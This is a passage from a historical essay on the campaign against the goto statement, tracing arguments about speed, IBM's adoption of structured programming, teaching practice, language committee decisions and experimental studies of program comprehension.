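The lines after "found" are the same as before, starting with the test of whether i is greater than n. This change brought back three gotos and cut the running time by about 12 per cent. Knuth argued that engineers in established fields would never call such an easy improvement marginal.

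The gain matters only in code that runs very often. In the same article Knuth wrote that programmers should forget about small efficiencies "about 97% of the time", and that "premature optimization is the root of all evil". Skarupke (2025), in *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper*, complains that people always misuse the quotation, and points out that Knuth's article isn't really about optimization. Knuth wanted programmers to measure first, find the small part of the program that takes most of the time, and then work hard on it. Hopkins had given similar advice, and preferred a slightly contorted procedure with a few gotos to rewriting the slow part in assembly language, a notation close to machine code.

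Procedure calls also slowed programs down. Knuth and Floyd had examined a program that tries possibilities one after another and goes back when it reaches a dead end. They could avoid goto by using a procedure that called itself, and they considered this version rather clean. But such programs typically make many millions of passes, and every call took extra time. They also wrote a version with neither goto nor the extra procedure, but found it debatable whether that was an improvement. According to the MathWorks post on Knuth's article, he also thought goto beneficial where a program chooses among many possible continuations.

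Speed is a stronger argument against a language with only while loops than against one that also has early exits. The doubled search loop has a single entry point, so it can be written with early exits. If the first item matches, the program leaves the loop. If the second matches, it adds one to i and leaves. Otherwise it adds two to i and repeats. This takes the same tests and additions as the version with goto. Knuth compared several proposals for early exits. In one, by Charles Zahn, a loop ran until one of several named events occurred, and the program then carried out the action for that event.

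### Could compilers remove the cost?

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimizing compiler also tries to make that code fast. Wulf thought speed was the compiler's job. He wrote that "more computing sins are committed in the name of efficiency" than for any other reason, "including blind stupidity". He granted that speed is crucial in some applications and in a few parts of every program.

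Wulf also argued that compilers could produce better code if a language had no goto. In a language that sets aside memory each time a block starts, a jump out of several blocks means extra work while the program runs, and the mere possibility of such jumps can slow down the rest of the program. A compiler also has to find a loop before it can improve it. IBM's Fortran-H compiler had to do considerable work to identify a loop structure that a Bliss compiler could read directly from the program text. Bliss programmers could build loops only from a few standard forms, so the compiler would never miss a chance to improve a loop because it was written in an unusual way.

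Hopkins, who worked at IBM, expected dropping goto to help compiler writers less, because control flow analysis was only a small part of the work of writing a compiler, even one that did a lot of it. Structured programs would also give compiler writers more to do. Programmers who avoid goto tend to use more procedures and more repeated code, and compiler writers would have to remove the resulting delay. Hopkins thought they should take on this work eagerly, so that programmers would not have to choose between clarity and speed.

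Henry Ledgard replied directly to Knuth in a report of November 1974, an early version of an article with Michael Marcotty. Ledgard agreed that some of Knuth's programs ran faster with goto, but noted that the gain never reached a factor of two. He thought a good optimizing compiler could make up the difference, because most of it came from repeated tests and actions, which a compiler can find and remove. No compiler could be expected to replace a slow search method with a fundamentally better one, so programmers should spend their time finding better methods.

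Ledgard also disputed that goto made any of Knuth's eight examples clearer. One example inserts an item into a tree, a structure in which each item can lead to two others. The goto version jumps back to the start from two places, while the other uses a loop and a true-or-false variable. Ledgard suggested that giving this variable a descriptive name, such as "empty space found", would leave hardly anything to debate.

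Ledgard had long believed that simple loops and conditionals were not enough for working programmers, and set out to find a problem that would prove it. The most promising one came from PL/I, where a programmer can refer to part of a record by a shortened name if the name fits only one part. If records A and X both contain a part called B, then "A.B" is legal but "B" alone is not. A program that checks such names seems to need exits from nested loops and jumps back to the start of a loop. Ledgard wrote a clear solution that used both. Converting it step by step into simple loops would have been tedious and made the program longer and slower. But when Ledgard designed a new solution using only simple loops and conditionals, it compared "quite favorably" with the first.

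Ledgard concluded that theorems about conversion have little practical importance, because programmers rarely convert a program from one form into another. They start from a problem and can choose a method that suits the constructs they have. This partly answers Hopkins and Knuth, but it also counts against Wulf, since Ledgard thought the value of even early exits was unproven. The test was small. The same person wrote and judged both solutions, having already worked out the problem once, and Ledgard acknowledged that clarity is highly subjective. Researchers later tested early exits on students.

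The argument about speed depended on good optimizing compilers, which Ledgard conceded were rare. A programmer with a slow inner loop in 1974 had to use the compiler that came with the machine, so Knuth's 12 per cent was a real saving. Better compilers would reduce the slowdown from giving up goto without any change in how people wrote their programs. In a lecture fifty years later, Leroy includes a routine, similar to the product search, that uses early exits instead of two gotos. The programmer has to write one short line twice, but the program runs just as fast.

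## How did the norm spread from a letter to ordinary practice?

The norm spread slowly, and different groups adopted it for different reasons. A circle of researchers took it up first. IBM then made it a working rule, teachers and consultants spread it to people who had never read Dijkstra, and most of the committees that define programming languages followed later. In 1976, eight years after the letter, computer science students at one American university wrote almost no gotos. In large programs by other users of the same computers, about one statement in eight was a goto.

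### Researchers who had broken with ALGOL

Wulf wrote in 1972 that the suggestion to ban goto had been "part of the computing folklore for several years" before Dijkstra's letter put it in print. Much of that folklore came from the people who worked on ALGOL, who were quarrelling by 1968.

The quarrel was over ALGOL 68, a large language with a notoriously difficult definition, which a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) was about to approve as ALGOL's successor. Seven members signed a one-page minority report that Dijkstra had drafted, which hardly mentions the language's details. Dijkstra wrote that programmers now faced tasks of a quite different scale and needed a tool that would help them, "by structure", to create sophisticated programs reliably. In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the historian Haigh (2010) takes this to mean that Dijkstra wanted languages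 to support or even enforce good practice, and no longer cared much how elegantly they expressed a program.

The dissidents then set up their own group, IFIP Working Group 2.3 on Programming Methodology, which first met in Oslo in July 1969. Six of its nine founders had signed the minority report or tried to write one. Hoare, Wirth and Naur soon joined. The group met for five days at a time, by invitation only, and usually kept no minutes. Its members published a great deal under their own names, but others in IFIP came to regard the group as an elite discussion club with no output. Through the mid-1970s, the members kept to a fairly consistent set of subjects: proofs of correctness, structured programming, programs that do several things at once, and languages to support all of these.

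Dijkstra's long essay "Notes on Structured Programming" began as one of the papers he photocopied and mailed to colleagues. It circulated from 1969 and appeared in a book in 1972. It gave readers who accepted the complaint about goto a way to design programs, which the two-page letter had not offered.

They also had a new reason to hurry, the idea of a "software crisis" of late, costly and unreliable programs. Historians of computing often say that participants at a NATO conference on software engineering in Garmisch, Germany, declared this crisis in October 1968. Haigh found the phrase only once in the conference proceedings, in an aside by the editors. Few people used it until Dijkstra did so four times in his 1972 lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, where he described Garmisch as the first open admission of the crisis. Haigh suggests that historians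 should instead say that Dijkstra proclaimed in 1972 that others had declared a crisis in 1968.

Neither the conference nor the lecture had much effect on programmers in business. Of the 53 full participants at Garmisch, 28 had contributed directly to ALGOL or to languages based on it. Nobody came from a bank, an insurance company or any other ordinary firm of the kind where most programmers worked. J. N. Buxton told the meeting that "99 percent of computers work tolerably satisfactorily", and mentioned business applications among the things that ran well. As late as 1975, according to a trade magazine article defending structured programming, "few data processing managers today even know of Dijkstra".

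Dijkstra was not trying to persuade those managers. In a 1977 letter to Working Group 2.3, he wrote that good programming was probably beyond the average programmer of the day. He hoped that a better qualified generation would gradually replace the present one, so someone else had to persuade the programmers already working.

### IBM turns an argument into a rule

Managers, IBM and Harlan Mills did a great deal to spread Dijkstra's idea, although Haigh includes all three in a long list of Dijkstra's passionate dislikes.

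By the middle of 1971, a small IBM team had built a showpiece for structured programming, an information system of some 85,000 lines for the *New York Times*. Mills said the project had a major effect on how IBM developed software. The team had combined several new techniques, including the "chief programmer team", in which one senior programmer designs the system and writes its most important parts while a few others support the work.

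A large organization cannot rely on every programmer to read an essay and agree with it. Mills found that Böhm and Jacopini's theorem was "especially valuable to management", because it let managers set a standard and then deal only with the exceptions. Programmers could no longer say that a problem was too difficult for a structured program, since the theorem guaranteed that one existed. A programmer who said that a structured program would be too slow had to write one and show that it was. By then, according to Mills, the programmer usually understood the problem much better and had found a good solution. If not, the programmer could use an unstructured version but had to document it well and verify it as an exception.

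This reversed the burden of proof. Hopkins had imagined a supervisor who looked for gotos after the program was running and asked the programmer to defend them. Under Mills's rule, the programmer had to justify a goto beforehand, which took real work. Mills compared the theorem to the result in hardware design that engineers can build any circuit in a broad class from And, Or and Not gates. An engineer who insisted those gates were not enough would lose credibility.

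The comparison slightly overstates what the theorem shows. The theorem proves that a structured version of a program can always be written, but it does not answer Hopkins's objection that this version may be harder to read. Mills's rule covered objections about difficulty and speed, but he did not explain what a manager should do if a programmer objected that the structured version was less clear. Still, a manager who could not judge the code could apply the rule, which might not have been true of a more careful version.

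Mills's second result from the theorem, which he called the top-down corollary, was that programmers can write the lines of a structured program in an order that lets them check each line using only the lines already written. This reversed the usual order, in which programmers worked out the hard inner loops first and left until last the instructions that told the operating system which programs to run and how to connect them. Mills allowed that people might still think from the bottom up, and perhaps do some trial coding that way, before they wrote the final text from the top down.

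This gave managers better estimates. When a team working in the old way reported that a project was 90 per cent complete, the rest could easily take as long as the work already done. Mills maintained that with solid top-down programming the last tenth took about a tenth of the effort. Standard layout and indentation also let programmers read one another's code every day and inspect it in meetings, so colleagues now saw gotos that once only the programmer who wrote them would have seen.

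Mills thought that education and higher expectations worked better than exhortation, and that the education should begin with managers. IBM also wrote for its customers. *An Introduction to Structured Programming in PL/I* (1977), the second edition of a manual for working programmers, describes structured programming as "a recently formalized programming style" and covers the theorem, the use of labels and GO TO, and how an organization can get started. *An Introduction to Structured Programming in FORTRAN* (1977) has a similar plan, with two sample programs and a chapter on using the technique in FORTRAN. IBM offered the FORTRAN manual as a starting point for a customer's own guidelines and sold a self-study course alongside it.

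Some organizations wrote their own guidelines. The CCTC, a computing centre of the US Defense Communications Agency, issued a manual on writing structured code by hand in FORTRAN and COBOL, with rules on layout and on the size of each part of a program. Its stated aims were to encourage experiments and to standardize the centre's approach. A programmer at such an organization might encounter the norm as a house rule, with the reasons for it given in an introduction.

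### Teaching the next generation

Wirth, who as editor had given Dijkstra's letter its title, also designed Pascal, the language that many students learned. He based it on a draft that the ALGOL committee had rejected in 1965 in favour of the design that became ALGOL 68. He published Pascal in 1970 and intended it partly for teaching. It was one of the most widely used languages of the 1980s, and the American Advanced Placement examination in computer science used it from 1984 until the late 1990s.

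Pascal has a goto statement, but using it is slightly awkward because the programmer must declare each label at the start of the block and the labels are bare numbers. The language also has convenient loops, conditionals and a case statement, so a student could finish a course in Pascal without needing a goto, even if nobody forbade it.

Others taught people who already knew how to program. In *The Elements of Programming Style* (1974), Brian Kernighan and P. J. Plauger took programs from textbooks, pointed out what was wrong and rewrote them. One of their many rules for clear writing was to avoid goto wherever the program stayed readable without it. That same year, the consultant Edward Yourdon founded a company that gave short courses in structured methods to business programmers, whom Working Group 2.3 did not reach.

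Zelkowitz (1976), in *Automatic Program Analysis and Evaluation*, studied whether such teaching changed what people wrote, using data from the University of Maryland's PL/I compiler, which recorded how many statements of each kind every program contained. Zelkowitz looked at two classes that did the same projects in an upper-level course on programming languages. Some of the students had taken a prerequisite course in which structured programming was a major topic, while others had skipped it. Both instructors told Zelkowitz that students were free to program as they pleased.

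In each class, the students who had taken the earlier course used fewer gotos than those who had not. They also wrote more comments. The compiler warned of too few comments in 17 per cent of their listings, against nearly 30 per cent for the others. When Zelkowitz sorted the groups by their overall mix of statements, those trained in structured programming fell close together.

But both groups in the second class used more gotos than either group in the first. The second class had more graduate and part-time students, many of them with work experience, and Zelkowitz thought they were less open to the instructor's influence. Only four students in the second class were known to have missed the earlier course, and students who skip a prerequisite may differ from the rest in other ways. The study supports the modest conclusion that a course could visibly affect how people programmed afterwards,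 even without a rule, and that the current teacher and earlier experience also mattered.

Teachers often passed on the norm without its reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories*, Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues mention, only as anecdote, introductory courses that tell students to avoid goto purely on Dijkstra's authority. They also cite an estimate that by 2002 people had written thousands of articles declaring one thing or another "considered harmful". Dijkstra had already complained, in a remark that Knuth printed in 1974, that "others are making a religion out of it", as if one simple trick could solve the conceptual problems of programming.

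### Getting around the old languages

A FORTRAN programmer in 1975 who wanted to follow the norm had a practical problem, because the language still had no while loop and no way to put a block of lines after a condition. One solution was to think in structured forms and translate them by hand. The loop from the shopkeeper's program would look something like this:

```
C     WHILE N IS NOT ZERO
   10 IF (N .EQ. 0) GO TO 20
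         TOTAL = TOTAL + N
         KOUNT = KOUNT + 1
         READ (5,100) N
         GO TO 10
C     END WHILE
   20 CONTINUE
```

The program contains two gotos and would pass Wulf's test, since the whole loop can be reduced to one box. A programmer who always builds loops this way gets most of the benefit. But nothing stops them from using the language's other jumps when tempted, and Mills thought the method took more discipline and dedication than many groups could manage.

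The alternative was a preprocessor, a program that translates an improved version of a language into the ordinary one. Kernighan's RATFOR, short for "rational FORTRAN", came out of Bell Laboratories in the mid-1970s and became one of the best known. In RATFOR the same loop is:

```
while (n != 0) {
    total = total + n
    count = count + 1
    read(5,100) n
}
```

RATFOR translated loops and conditionals into FORTRAN with gotos and labels, which the ordinary compiler accepted. Kernighan and Plauger used it for the programs in their next book, *Software Tools* (1976). Bell Laboratories also had a program that found the loops and conditionals built from gotos in existing FORTRAN and rewrote them in RATFOR.

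Preprocessors added a step that took time and money, and the FORTRAN they produced was full of artificial labels and variables. When something went wrong, programmers were tempted to correct the translated code directly, after which the readable version no longer matched the program that ran. Mills blamed these two unsatisfactory choices for the slow progress of structured programming in FORTRAN and COBOL. He thought assembly language was, oddly, probably the easiest to adapt, because its programmers could already define their own shorthand for groups of instructions. IBM's team wrote NASA's Skylab simulation system that way.

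### What the language committees changed

The FORTRAN and COBOL committees had to consider a huge number of existing programs. They added new forms first and removed old ones much later or not at all.

| Language | What it offered in place of jumps | What happened to jumps |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN 77 (approved 1978) | Blocks after IF and ELSE | No more jumping out of a DO loop and back in; other jumps stayed |
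| Modula-2 (about 1980) | Loops with an exit in the middle | No goto |
| COBOL-85 | END-IF and similar endings, loops written in place, a case statement | ALTER marked for removal; GO TO stayed |
| Fortran 90 | Early exits, a while loop, a case statement | Assigned GO TO and three-way IF marked "obsolescent" |
| Fortran 95 | | Assigned GO TO deleted; computed GO TO marked "obsolescent" |
| Java (1995) | Early exits from named blocks and loops | No goto |
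| Fortran 2018 | | Three-way IF deleted |

The FORTRAN committee's first restriction removed the exception in IBM's 1956 manual that let a program leave a loop temporarily and then return. The committees then targeted the jumps that were hardest for a reader to follow. FORTRAN's assigned GO TO jumps to whichever label a variable currently holds, so the line doesn't show where execution will go. COBOL's ALTER is worse because it changes the destination of a GO TO elsewhere in the program while the program is running, so a reader who finds "GO TO PARAGRAPH-A" cannot be sure that it still leads there. This is close to the self-modifying code that Dijkstra had recalled from the early machines. COBOL's committee finally dropped ALTER in 2002.

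Programmers can still use a feature after the Fortran committee marks it obsolescent. The label is a warning that a later committee may delete the feature, and it gives programmers years to replace it. The three-way IF, which Leavenworth had blamed for corrupting a generation of programmers, was deleted 62 years after it appeared in IBM's manual. Even then, compiler makers could keep supporting it so that old programs would still work. The plain GO TO is still part of Fortran, and the committee has never marked it obsolescent.

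Designers of new languages could leave out goto without breaking old programs. Wirth kept it in Pascal but left it out of Modula-2 about ten years later, after adding a loop that could end in the middle. Java's designers also left it out and gave programmers a way to exit nested loops. Programmers using Modula-2 or Java couldn't use goto, whatever they thought of it. But most programmers had already been avoiding goto for years by the time Java appeared, so its designers were mostly confirming an existing habit.

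### How far the norm had reached by 1976

Data from the Maryland compiler show that practice was still uneven when, by Mills's account, the public argument had ended. Zelkowitz counted statements in the student programs and in 336 programs by people outside computer science.

| Who wrote the programs | Programs | Statements | goto | while loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students, under 300 statements | 545 | 44,320 | 0.73% | 2.43% |
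| Computer science students, longer programs | 14 | 5,516 | 0.61% | 2.21% |
| Other users, under 300 statements | 292 | 18,092 | 3.57% | 1.19% |
| Other users, longer programs | 44 | 37,279 | 13.21% | 0.19% |

The long programs by other users average about 110 gotos and fewer than two while loops each. The students' programs have at least three while loops for every goto. Zelkowitz took this as a sign that the teaching was working, at least for code that an instructor would mark.

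PL/I already had while loops and blocks after conditions, so the lack of these forms, which held back FORTRAN programmers, cannot explain the difference. Some of it may come from the work itself, since the other users did more numerical calculation and the students wrote more systems software. But subject matter alone is unlikely to explain a factor of more than twenty. Training and habit probably account for much of it, so a better language was evidently not enough to change how people wrote.

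Industrial programs seem to have resembled those of the other users. *An Analysis of Some Commercial PL/I Programs* (Elshoff, 1976) examined 120 programs in regular use at several General Motors computing centres, and Zelkowitz found the profile of the Maryland users' programs "quite similar" to Elshoff's. Many programs in commercial use had probably been written some years earlier, so such counts lag behind the habits of people writing new code.

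All these figures compare different groups at about the same time, so they do not show a decline. The long-run decline is still clear in broad terms. In 2015, Nagappan and colleagues searched over two million C files and found at least one goto in only 11.5 per cent of the files and 26.6 per cent of the projects. These results cannot be combined with the earlier figures to calculate a rate of decline, because the earlier figures are shares of statements and C programmers have early exits that many programmers of the 1970s lacked.

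### Why did so many different people agree?

Historians disagree about what drove this change. *Cultures of Programming* (Petricek, 2025) describes programming as a meeting of several cultures that exchange ideas and also clash, with roots in fields such as mathematics, electrical engineering and business management. In lecture slides on the same theme, Petricek (2023) contrasts an engineer's reading of Dijkstra's letter, that goto made code hard to understand, with a mathematician's reading, that goto prevented people from working out what a program does from what its parts do.

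Managers had their own interpretation. *Managerial culture*, a panel from an exhibition on Petricek's ideas, defines that culture by the belief that a project's success depends more on a suitable process and team structure than on individual skill. The panel's example is SAGE, an American air defence system of the late 1950s. Its programming team grew from 20 people to 2,000 when the country had about 200 skilled programmers. A manager in that position could not hire enough skilled people and would naturally welcome a standard way of building programs.

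On this view, the groups could agree on a practice while disagreeing about its purpose. Dijkstra wanted proofs and fewer, better programmers, and IBM's customers wanted projects that finished on time, but both could tell programmers to avoid goto. The account fits the evidence well, although Mills does not fit neatly into one culture. He gave managers a rule they could enforce, then complained that people had taken the easy parts of structured programming and left out the mathematics.

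The sociologist Philip Kraft offered a harsher explanation in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He argued that structured programming appealed to managers because it let them divide the work into standard pieces, give those pieces to less skilled people and replace anyone who left. In his view, programmers had enjoyed unusual independence, and managers wanted to regain control of the work.

Some of what Mills wrote supports Kraft. Mills welcomed programming's change from a private activity to a public one, used a theorem to shift the burden of proof onto the programmer, and valued code that others could inspect daily. But IBM's training also required more of programmers, including a practical method for reasoning about whether their programs were correct, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the norm made skill unnecessary. And some of the earliest programmers to give up goto weren't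 under pressure from a manager. Wulf's colleagues chose to work in Bliss, and Maryland's students avoided goto even though their instructors allowed it. Kraft's account is better at explaining why some employers liked the norm than why programmers came to hold it themselves.

Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of the programming profession, also stresses management. As Haigh summarizes his work, the pressure to rationalize programming came from "traditional middle-level managers" in ordinary firms, who could use talk of a software crisis to make computer specialists look bad. Haigh objects that no such managers attended the Garmisch conference, and that in the early 1970s the people discussing the crisis were still mostly academics and systems programmers. Haigh thinks the crisis served Dijkstra's campaign to remake programming as a branch of applied mathematics.

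Haigh's argument is stronger for 1968 and the years just after it. His evidence does not show that managers were unimportant later, and he agrees that from the late 1970s software engineering developed with less and less connection to its founders' aims. Dijkstra would have accepted that, since he wrote in 1993 that the term "software engineering" had lost all its technical content as soon as it reached the United States, where it was "a godsend" for managers. In a history dissertation, Zepcevski sees new methods and languages as repeated attempts to solve the same problems, especially complexity and the difficulty of checking that a program is right. Zepcevski rejects the story programmers like to tell, in which methods improved steadily as people understood programming better.

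A later proposal by Mills is a useful test of these explanations. In 1986 he argued that arrays, numbered lists in which a program can reach any item at any time, give "arbitrary access to data just as gotos represent arbitrary access to instructions". They also make proofs much longer. Mills wanted programmers to replace them with more restricted structures, such as a queue, where a program can take items only in the order they arrived. He cited a system of some 35,000 lines that programmers had built this way, with good results. Programmers went on using arrays, even though the mathematical case resembled the one against goto, the advocate was the same, and managers had the same interest in reliable programs.

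## Did evidence settle the argument?

Evidence helped persuade managers, but it did not settle the argument. The most impressive results came from two IBM projects that changed several working methods at once, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from avoiding goto. Most of the controlled experiments came after the public debate had died down. They gave some support for using nested code instead of jumps, but also suggested that banning early exits led students to make errors.

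### Two projects that impressed managers

IBM's showpiece system for the *New York Times* let people search the newspaper's reference material from more than a hundred terminals. According to Mills, an internal IBM study found the project five times as productive as others of similar size and complexity. The system's performance also countered the worry about speed, since it handled as much work on a System/360 Model 40 as IBM had expected from the larger Model 50.

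The newspaper had little experience of running such a system, so IBM agreed to maintain it for the first year. IBM therefore had a full record of the system's faults, which its employee Terry Baker published. The system crashed once that year, while comparable systems of the time typically crashed several times a day. IBM made 25 changes to the 85,000 lines, most of them in a data-editing part added after the project began. About a third of the changes corrected definite errors, a third reflected new requirements, and a third could count as either. That is roughly eight definite errors, or 0.1 per thousand lines.

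The other project was much larger. IBM wrote the software for NASA's Apollo flights and then for the Skylab space station, with some 400 programmers working for three years on each. Both systems had two halves of similar complexity. The mission half controlled the spacecraft in flight, and the simulation half imitated the spacecraft so that astronauts and flight controllers could train. On Skylab, only the simulation team used the new methods:

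| | Apollo, 1968–71 | Skylab, 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission software | Older methods | Older methods, about the same productivity as Apollo |
| Simulation software | Older methods, about the same productivity as the mission half | Top-down structured programming, three times the productivity |

The Skylab simulation team also had far less trouble putting the parts together. Most projects of the time needed much more computer time at that stage because of unexpected problems, but the Skylab simulation's use of computer time stayed level.

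Mills called these results "decisive". They are better evidence than the Times figures because they include a comparison. Both halves of the Apollo work had gone at about the same pace, and the mission half of Skylab went no faster, so a general improvement at IBM cannot explain the difference. The Skylab simulation software was also about twice the size of Apollo's, which should have made it harder to write. But the comparison is still between only two teams, and the leader of the team that did better, Sam James, had chosen to try the new approach.

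### What else had changed

On both projects, avoiding goto was a small part of what was new. The Times team worked under a chief programmer, designed from the top down, kept all its code in a shared library and read one another's programs closely. Mills thought structured programming had made these practices possible, but he acknowledged they contributed to the results. IBM promoted structured programming and these practices together. *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) introduced IBM's customers to six techniques, including structured programming and the structured walk-through, a meeting in which a programmer takes colleagues through a piece of work and they look for errors.

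Code review may account for much of the low error rate. In *Science and Substance*, Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass (1994) found little hard evidence for most software methods. Inspections were an exception, and studies consistently found them to be the cheapest and most effective way to find faults. Baker, in *Organizing for Structured Programming*, wrote that structured code made reviews much easier but that a team could also review unstructured code. Giving up goto may therefore have reduced errors partly by helping colleagues find them.

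Baker also estimated that coding and debugging individual modules took about 20 per cent of the effort in developing software, which makes it hard to credit the fivefold gain to giving up goto. Even if a new style of coding had reduced that work to nothing, the same staff would have produced only a quarter more. Clearer code can also save time in testing and integration, but a fivefold gain requires large savings in almost every part of a project.

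The people on a project matter too. Baker noted that earlier studies by the System Development Corporation had found that programmers' experience and ability most influenced cost and schedule. Mantei (1981) later reassessed the Times project in *The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* and attributed its success to a small team, well-organized information handling, and a leader who could cope with all the communication. A less experienced leader or a more complex problem might have changed the outcome. Mantei cited Yourdon's view that effective chief programmers are rare and that most so-called chief programmer teams had someone less suitable in charge.

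Mantei also questioned whether meeting the delivery date made the team's project a success, since a good system should also be usable, affordable and easy to modify. The measure of success matters because programmers tend to achieve whatever goal someone sets them. Fenton and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gerald Weinberg and a colleague gave each of six teams a different goal. Each team did well on its own goal and poorly on the other five.

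IBM was reporting on methods it was also teaching to its customers, and outsiders could not check the internal study. The story has since become exaggerated. The IT History Society's *Harlan B. Mills* says that Mills finished the Times system "single-handedly" in six months and that conventional methods would have taken 30 person-years. In Mills's own account, a team of four, later eleven, worked on it for two years.

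### The hungry hare

In 1975 Shneiderman complained in *Experimental testing in programming languages, stylistic considerations and design techniques* that the experimental evidence for replacing goto with sequence, choice and repetition "has never been collected or reported". He wrote that Baker's success came from a single project and that personal testimonials were not enough. The nearest thing to a test was a small experiment that Sime, Green and Guest published in 1973. Shneiderman considered it an initial confirmation, even though it did not mention structured programming.

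*Conditional Statements and Program Coding* (Vessey and Weber, 1982) describes an experiment by Sime and his colleagues. Beginners learned one of two tiny artificial languages, which handled choices either by jumping to labels or by nesting one condition inside another. They then wrote five programs that followed recipes to feed a "mechanical hare", and a sound signalled when the food was wrong. Six weeks later they learned the other language and solved the same problems.

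More beginners ran out of time with jumps than with nesting. Those who used jumps also took longer over each problem and made more semantic errors, in which a program runs but does the wrong thing. Switching from nesting to jumps was harder than switching from jumps to nesting.

The researchers then tried two forms of nesting. One marked each block with "begin" and "end", much as ALGOL does. The other repeated the condition, with "not" in front of it where the alternative started. The following two programs, in a simplified notation, boil anything hard, fry anything soft and juicy, and roast the rest. The first uses jumps, and the second uses nesting with repeated conditions:

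```
    if hard goto A
    if juicy goto B
    roast
    stop
A:  boil
    stop
B:  fry
    stop
```

```
if hard
    boil
not hard
    if juicy
        fry
    not juicy
        roast
    end juicy
end hard
```

Three groups with no programming experience each learned one language. Their results do not show a simple victory for nesting:

| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic errors | Repeated conditions | Begin and end | Jumps |
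| Syntax errors (breaking the language's rules) | Repeated conditions | Jumps | Begin and end |
| Problems solved at the first attempt | Jumps | Repeated conditions | Begin and end |
| Speed of correcting errors | Repeated conditions | Jumps | Begin and end |
| Finishing all five problems (differences could be chance) | Jumps | Repeated conditions | Begin and end |

The form closest to the languages reformers recommended came last on four of the five measures. Beginners who used it made fewer semantic errors than those who used jumps, but they struggled with its punctuation. The way a language expressed nesting evidently mattered a great deal.

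To explain the results, Sime and his colleagues distinguished two tasks. In tracing, a reader starts with the facts and works out what the program will do. If something is soft and dry, for example, both programs above roast it. The reverse task, which they called taxonomizing, is to start with an action and work out when the program performs it. To learn when the second program fries, a reader looks at the lines enclosing "fry" and sees "juicy" and "not hard". In the first program, the reader has to find the jump to B, then notice that an earlier line sent hard things elsewhere.

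Green tested both tasks on experienced programmers. In tracing, they were slightly slower with jumps than with nesting, and the two forms of nesting did not differ reliably. In taxonomizing, they were slowest with jumps, faster with "begin" and "end", and fastest with repeated conditions. The taxonomizing result is probably the closest these experiments came to testing Dijkstra's argument, which concerned what a reader can conclude from a position in the text. It supports him, though only for very short programs without loops.

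Vessey and Weber had two objections to the hare experiments. First, the beginners had learned mainly from written instructions, apparently without training in how to design or debug a program, so the differences might shrink once people had learned a sound method. Second, only the nested programs were indented, so some of their apparent advantage may have come from layout. Green maintained that code with jumps cannot in general be indented, but Vessey and Weber argued that a slight change to the artificial language would allow indentation and make the language more like real ones.

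### Other tests of structured code

Other researchers compared whole programs. *An Experimental Investigation of the Effect of Program Structure on Program Understanding* (Love, 1977) tested whether simpler control flow makes a program easier to understand. Love assumed that people remember best what they understand, so he showed subjects pieces of code for a fixed time and counted the lines they could then write down correctly and in order. He had few subjects, and the results were inconclusive.

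In 1976, Lucas and Kaplan found that students told to avoid goto had more trouble writing a first program than students who could use it, but that structured programs were easier to modify. A ban can therefore look like a failure if researchers measure only the first task, particularly when people are still learning to work without goto.

In 1979 Sheppard and colleagues reported experiments with professional programmers. Deliberately tangled programs were harder to understand, but a strictly structured version had no clear advantage over one that allowed a few sensible jumps. Roberts cites the study in *Loop Exits and Structured Programming* as evidence that exiting from the middle of a loop does not make a program less readable.

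Basili and Reiter's 1981 experiment was closer to a real project. Students at the University of Maryland built a small compiler, either alone, in teams that worked as they liked, or in teams that followed a set of disciplined methods. The disciplined teams needed fewer computer runs and made fewer changes to their code. Unlike the Times project, the experiment had comparison groups. But the disciplined teams used several methods together, including top-down design and code reading, so the experiment could not show what avoiding goto had contributed.

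Researchers read this evidence differently. Vessey and Weber quote Shneiderman, who by 1980 was confident that the choice of control structures makes a significant difference. He thought the evidence supported an anecdote that the number of bugs in a program rises with the square of the number of gotos. Sheil replied that "the evidence suggests only that deliberately chaotic control structure degrades performance". Sheil's reading fits the experiments better. None of them measured anything like a square law, and it is easy for a well-structured program to do better than a deliberately tangled one.

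Vessey and Weber reviewed the field in *Research on Structured Programming* (1984). They found relatively few formal studies, even though academics and practitioners had widely accepted structured programming, and judged the evidence generally weak. According to Fenton and colleagues, Vessey and Weber blamed "poor theory, poor hypothesis, and poor methodology".

The experiments gave the norm only weak support, but that isn't evidence against it. Most of them used short programs, and the case against goto depends largely on how hard it is to search a long one. Shneiderman warned in 1975 that the techniques suited to beginners and short programs could differ substantially from those suited to professionals and large projects. He mentioned an experiment by Newsted in which comments and meaningful names seemed to hinder people reading FORTRAN programs of fewer than 30 lines, a result that doesn't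 justify leaving comments out of large programs.

### What strict rules cost students

Some of the clearest results concerned the strictest form of the norm against goto, which also forbids early exits. Standard Pascal had no early exit, so students who learned it had to follow this rule unless they used goto.

In 1980 Henry Shapiro published a study of students who had to write a program that searched a list for a value. Roberts reports that all the students who used a counting loop and jumped out with a goto when they found the value wrote correct programs. Another 42 students tried to write the program without an explicit exit, and only seven of them succeeded.

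The difference is large, but the students seem to have chosen their own approach. If the more confident students were more likely to use goto, the comparison exaggerates how much it helped. Even so, a failure rate of more than 80 per cent suggests that this common task was much harder without an exit.

Pascal made the search difficult to write without an exit. The natural version joins the two tests, as in Knuth and Floyd's rewrite: while i is no greater than n and item i is not x, add one to i. If the list fills all the space set aside for it and x is missing, i eventually passes the last position. The first test then fails, which should end the loop, but a Pascal program may still carry out the second test, which looks beyond the end of the list and causes an error. Three of the five best-selling Pascal textbooks avoided this by testing whether i was less than n and checking the last item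 after the loop. Their programs were correct for the problem as the books had set it up, but if a student adapted one to a list that could be empty, it would look at a first item that did not exist.

The other two textbooks used a true-or-false variable called "found". Roberts counted 11 lines in that solution. The same work takes three lines with an early return. Even the best students at Stanford, where Roberts taught, had trouble reproducing the Pascal solution after the course. When Stanford moved to C and taught the version with an early return, students who understood arrays understood the search at once.

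Elliot Soloway, Jeffrey Bonar and Kate Ehrlich of Yale University tested early exits more directly in a study published in 1983. They asked students with different amounts of experience to write a program that averaged a list of numbers ending in a special value. This is the loop-and-a-half problem again. One group used ordinary Pascal, and the other used Pascal L, a version whose only loop let the program leave from the middle.

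Most students preferred to read a number and then process it. Pascal L let them write the loop in that order, while ordinary Pascal pushed them towards writing the read statement twice. At every level of experience, students using Pascal L were more likely to write a correct program, although they had seen its loop for only a few minutes.

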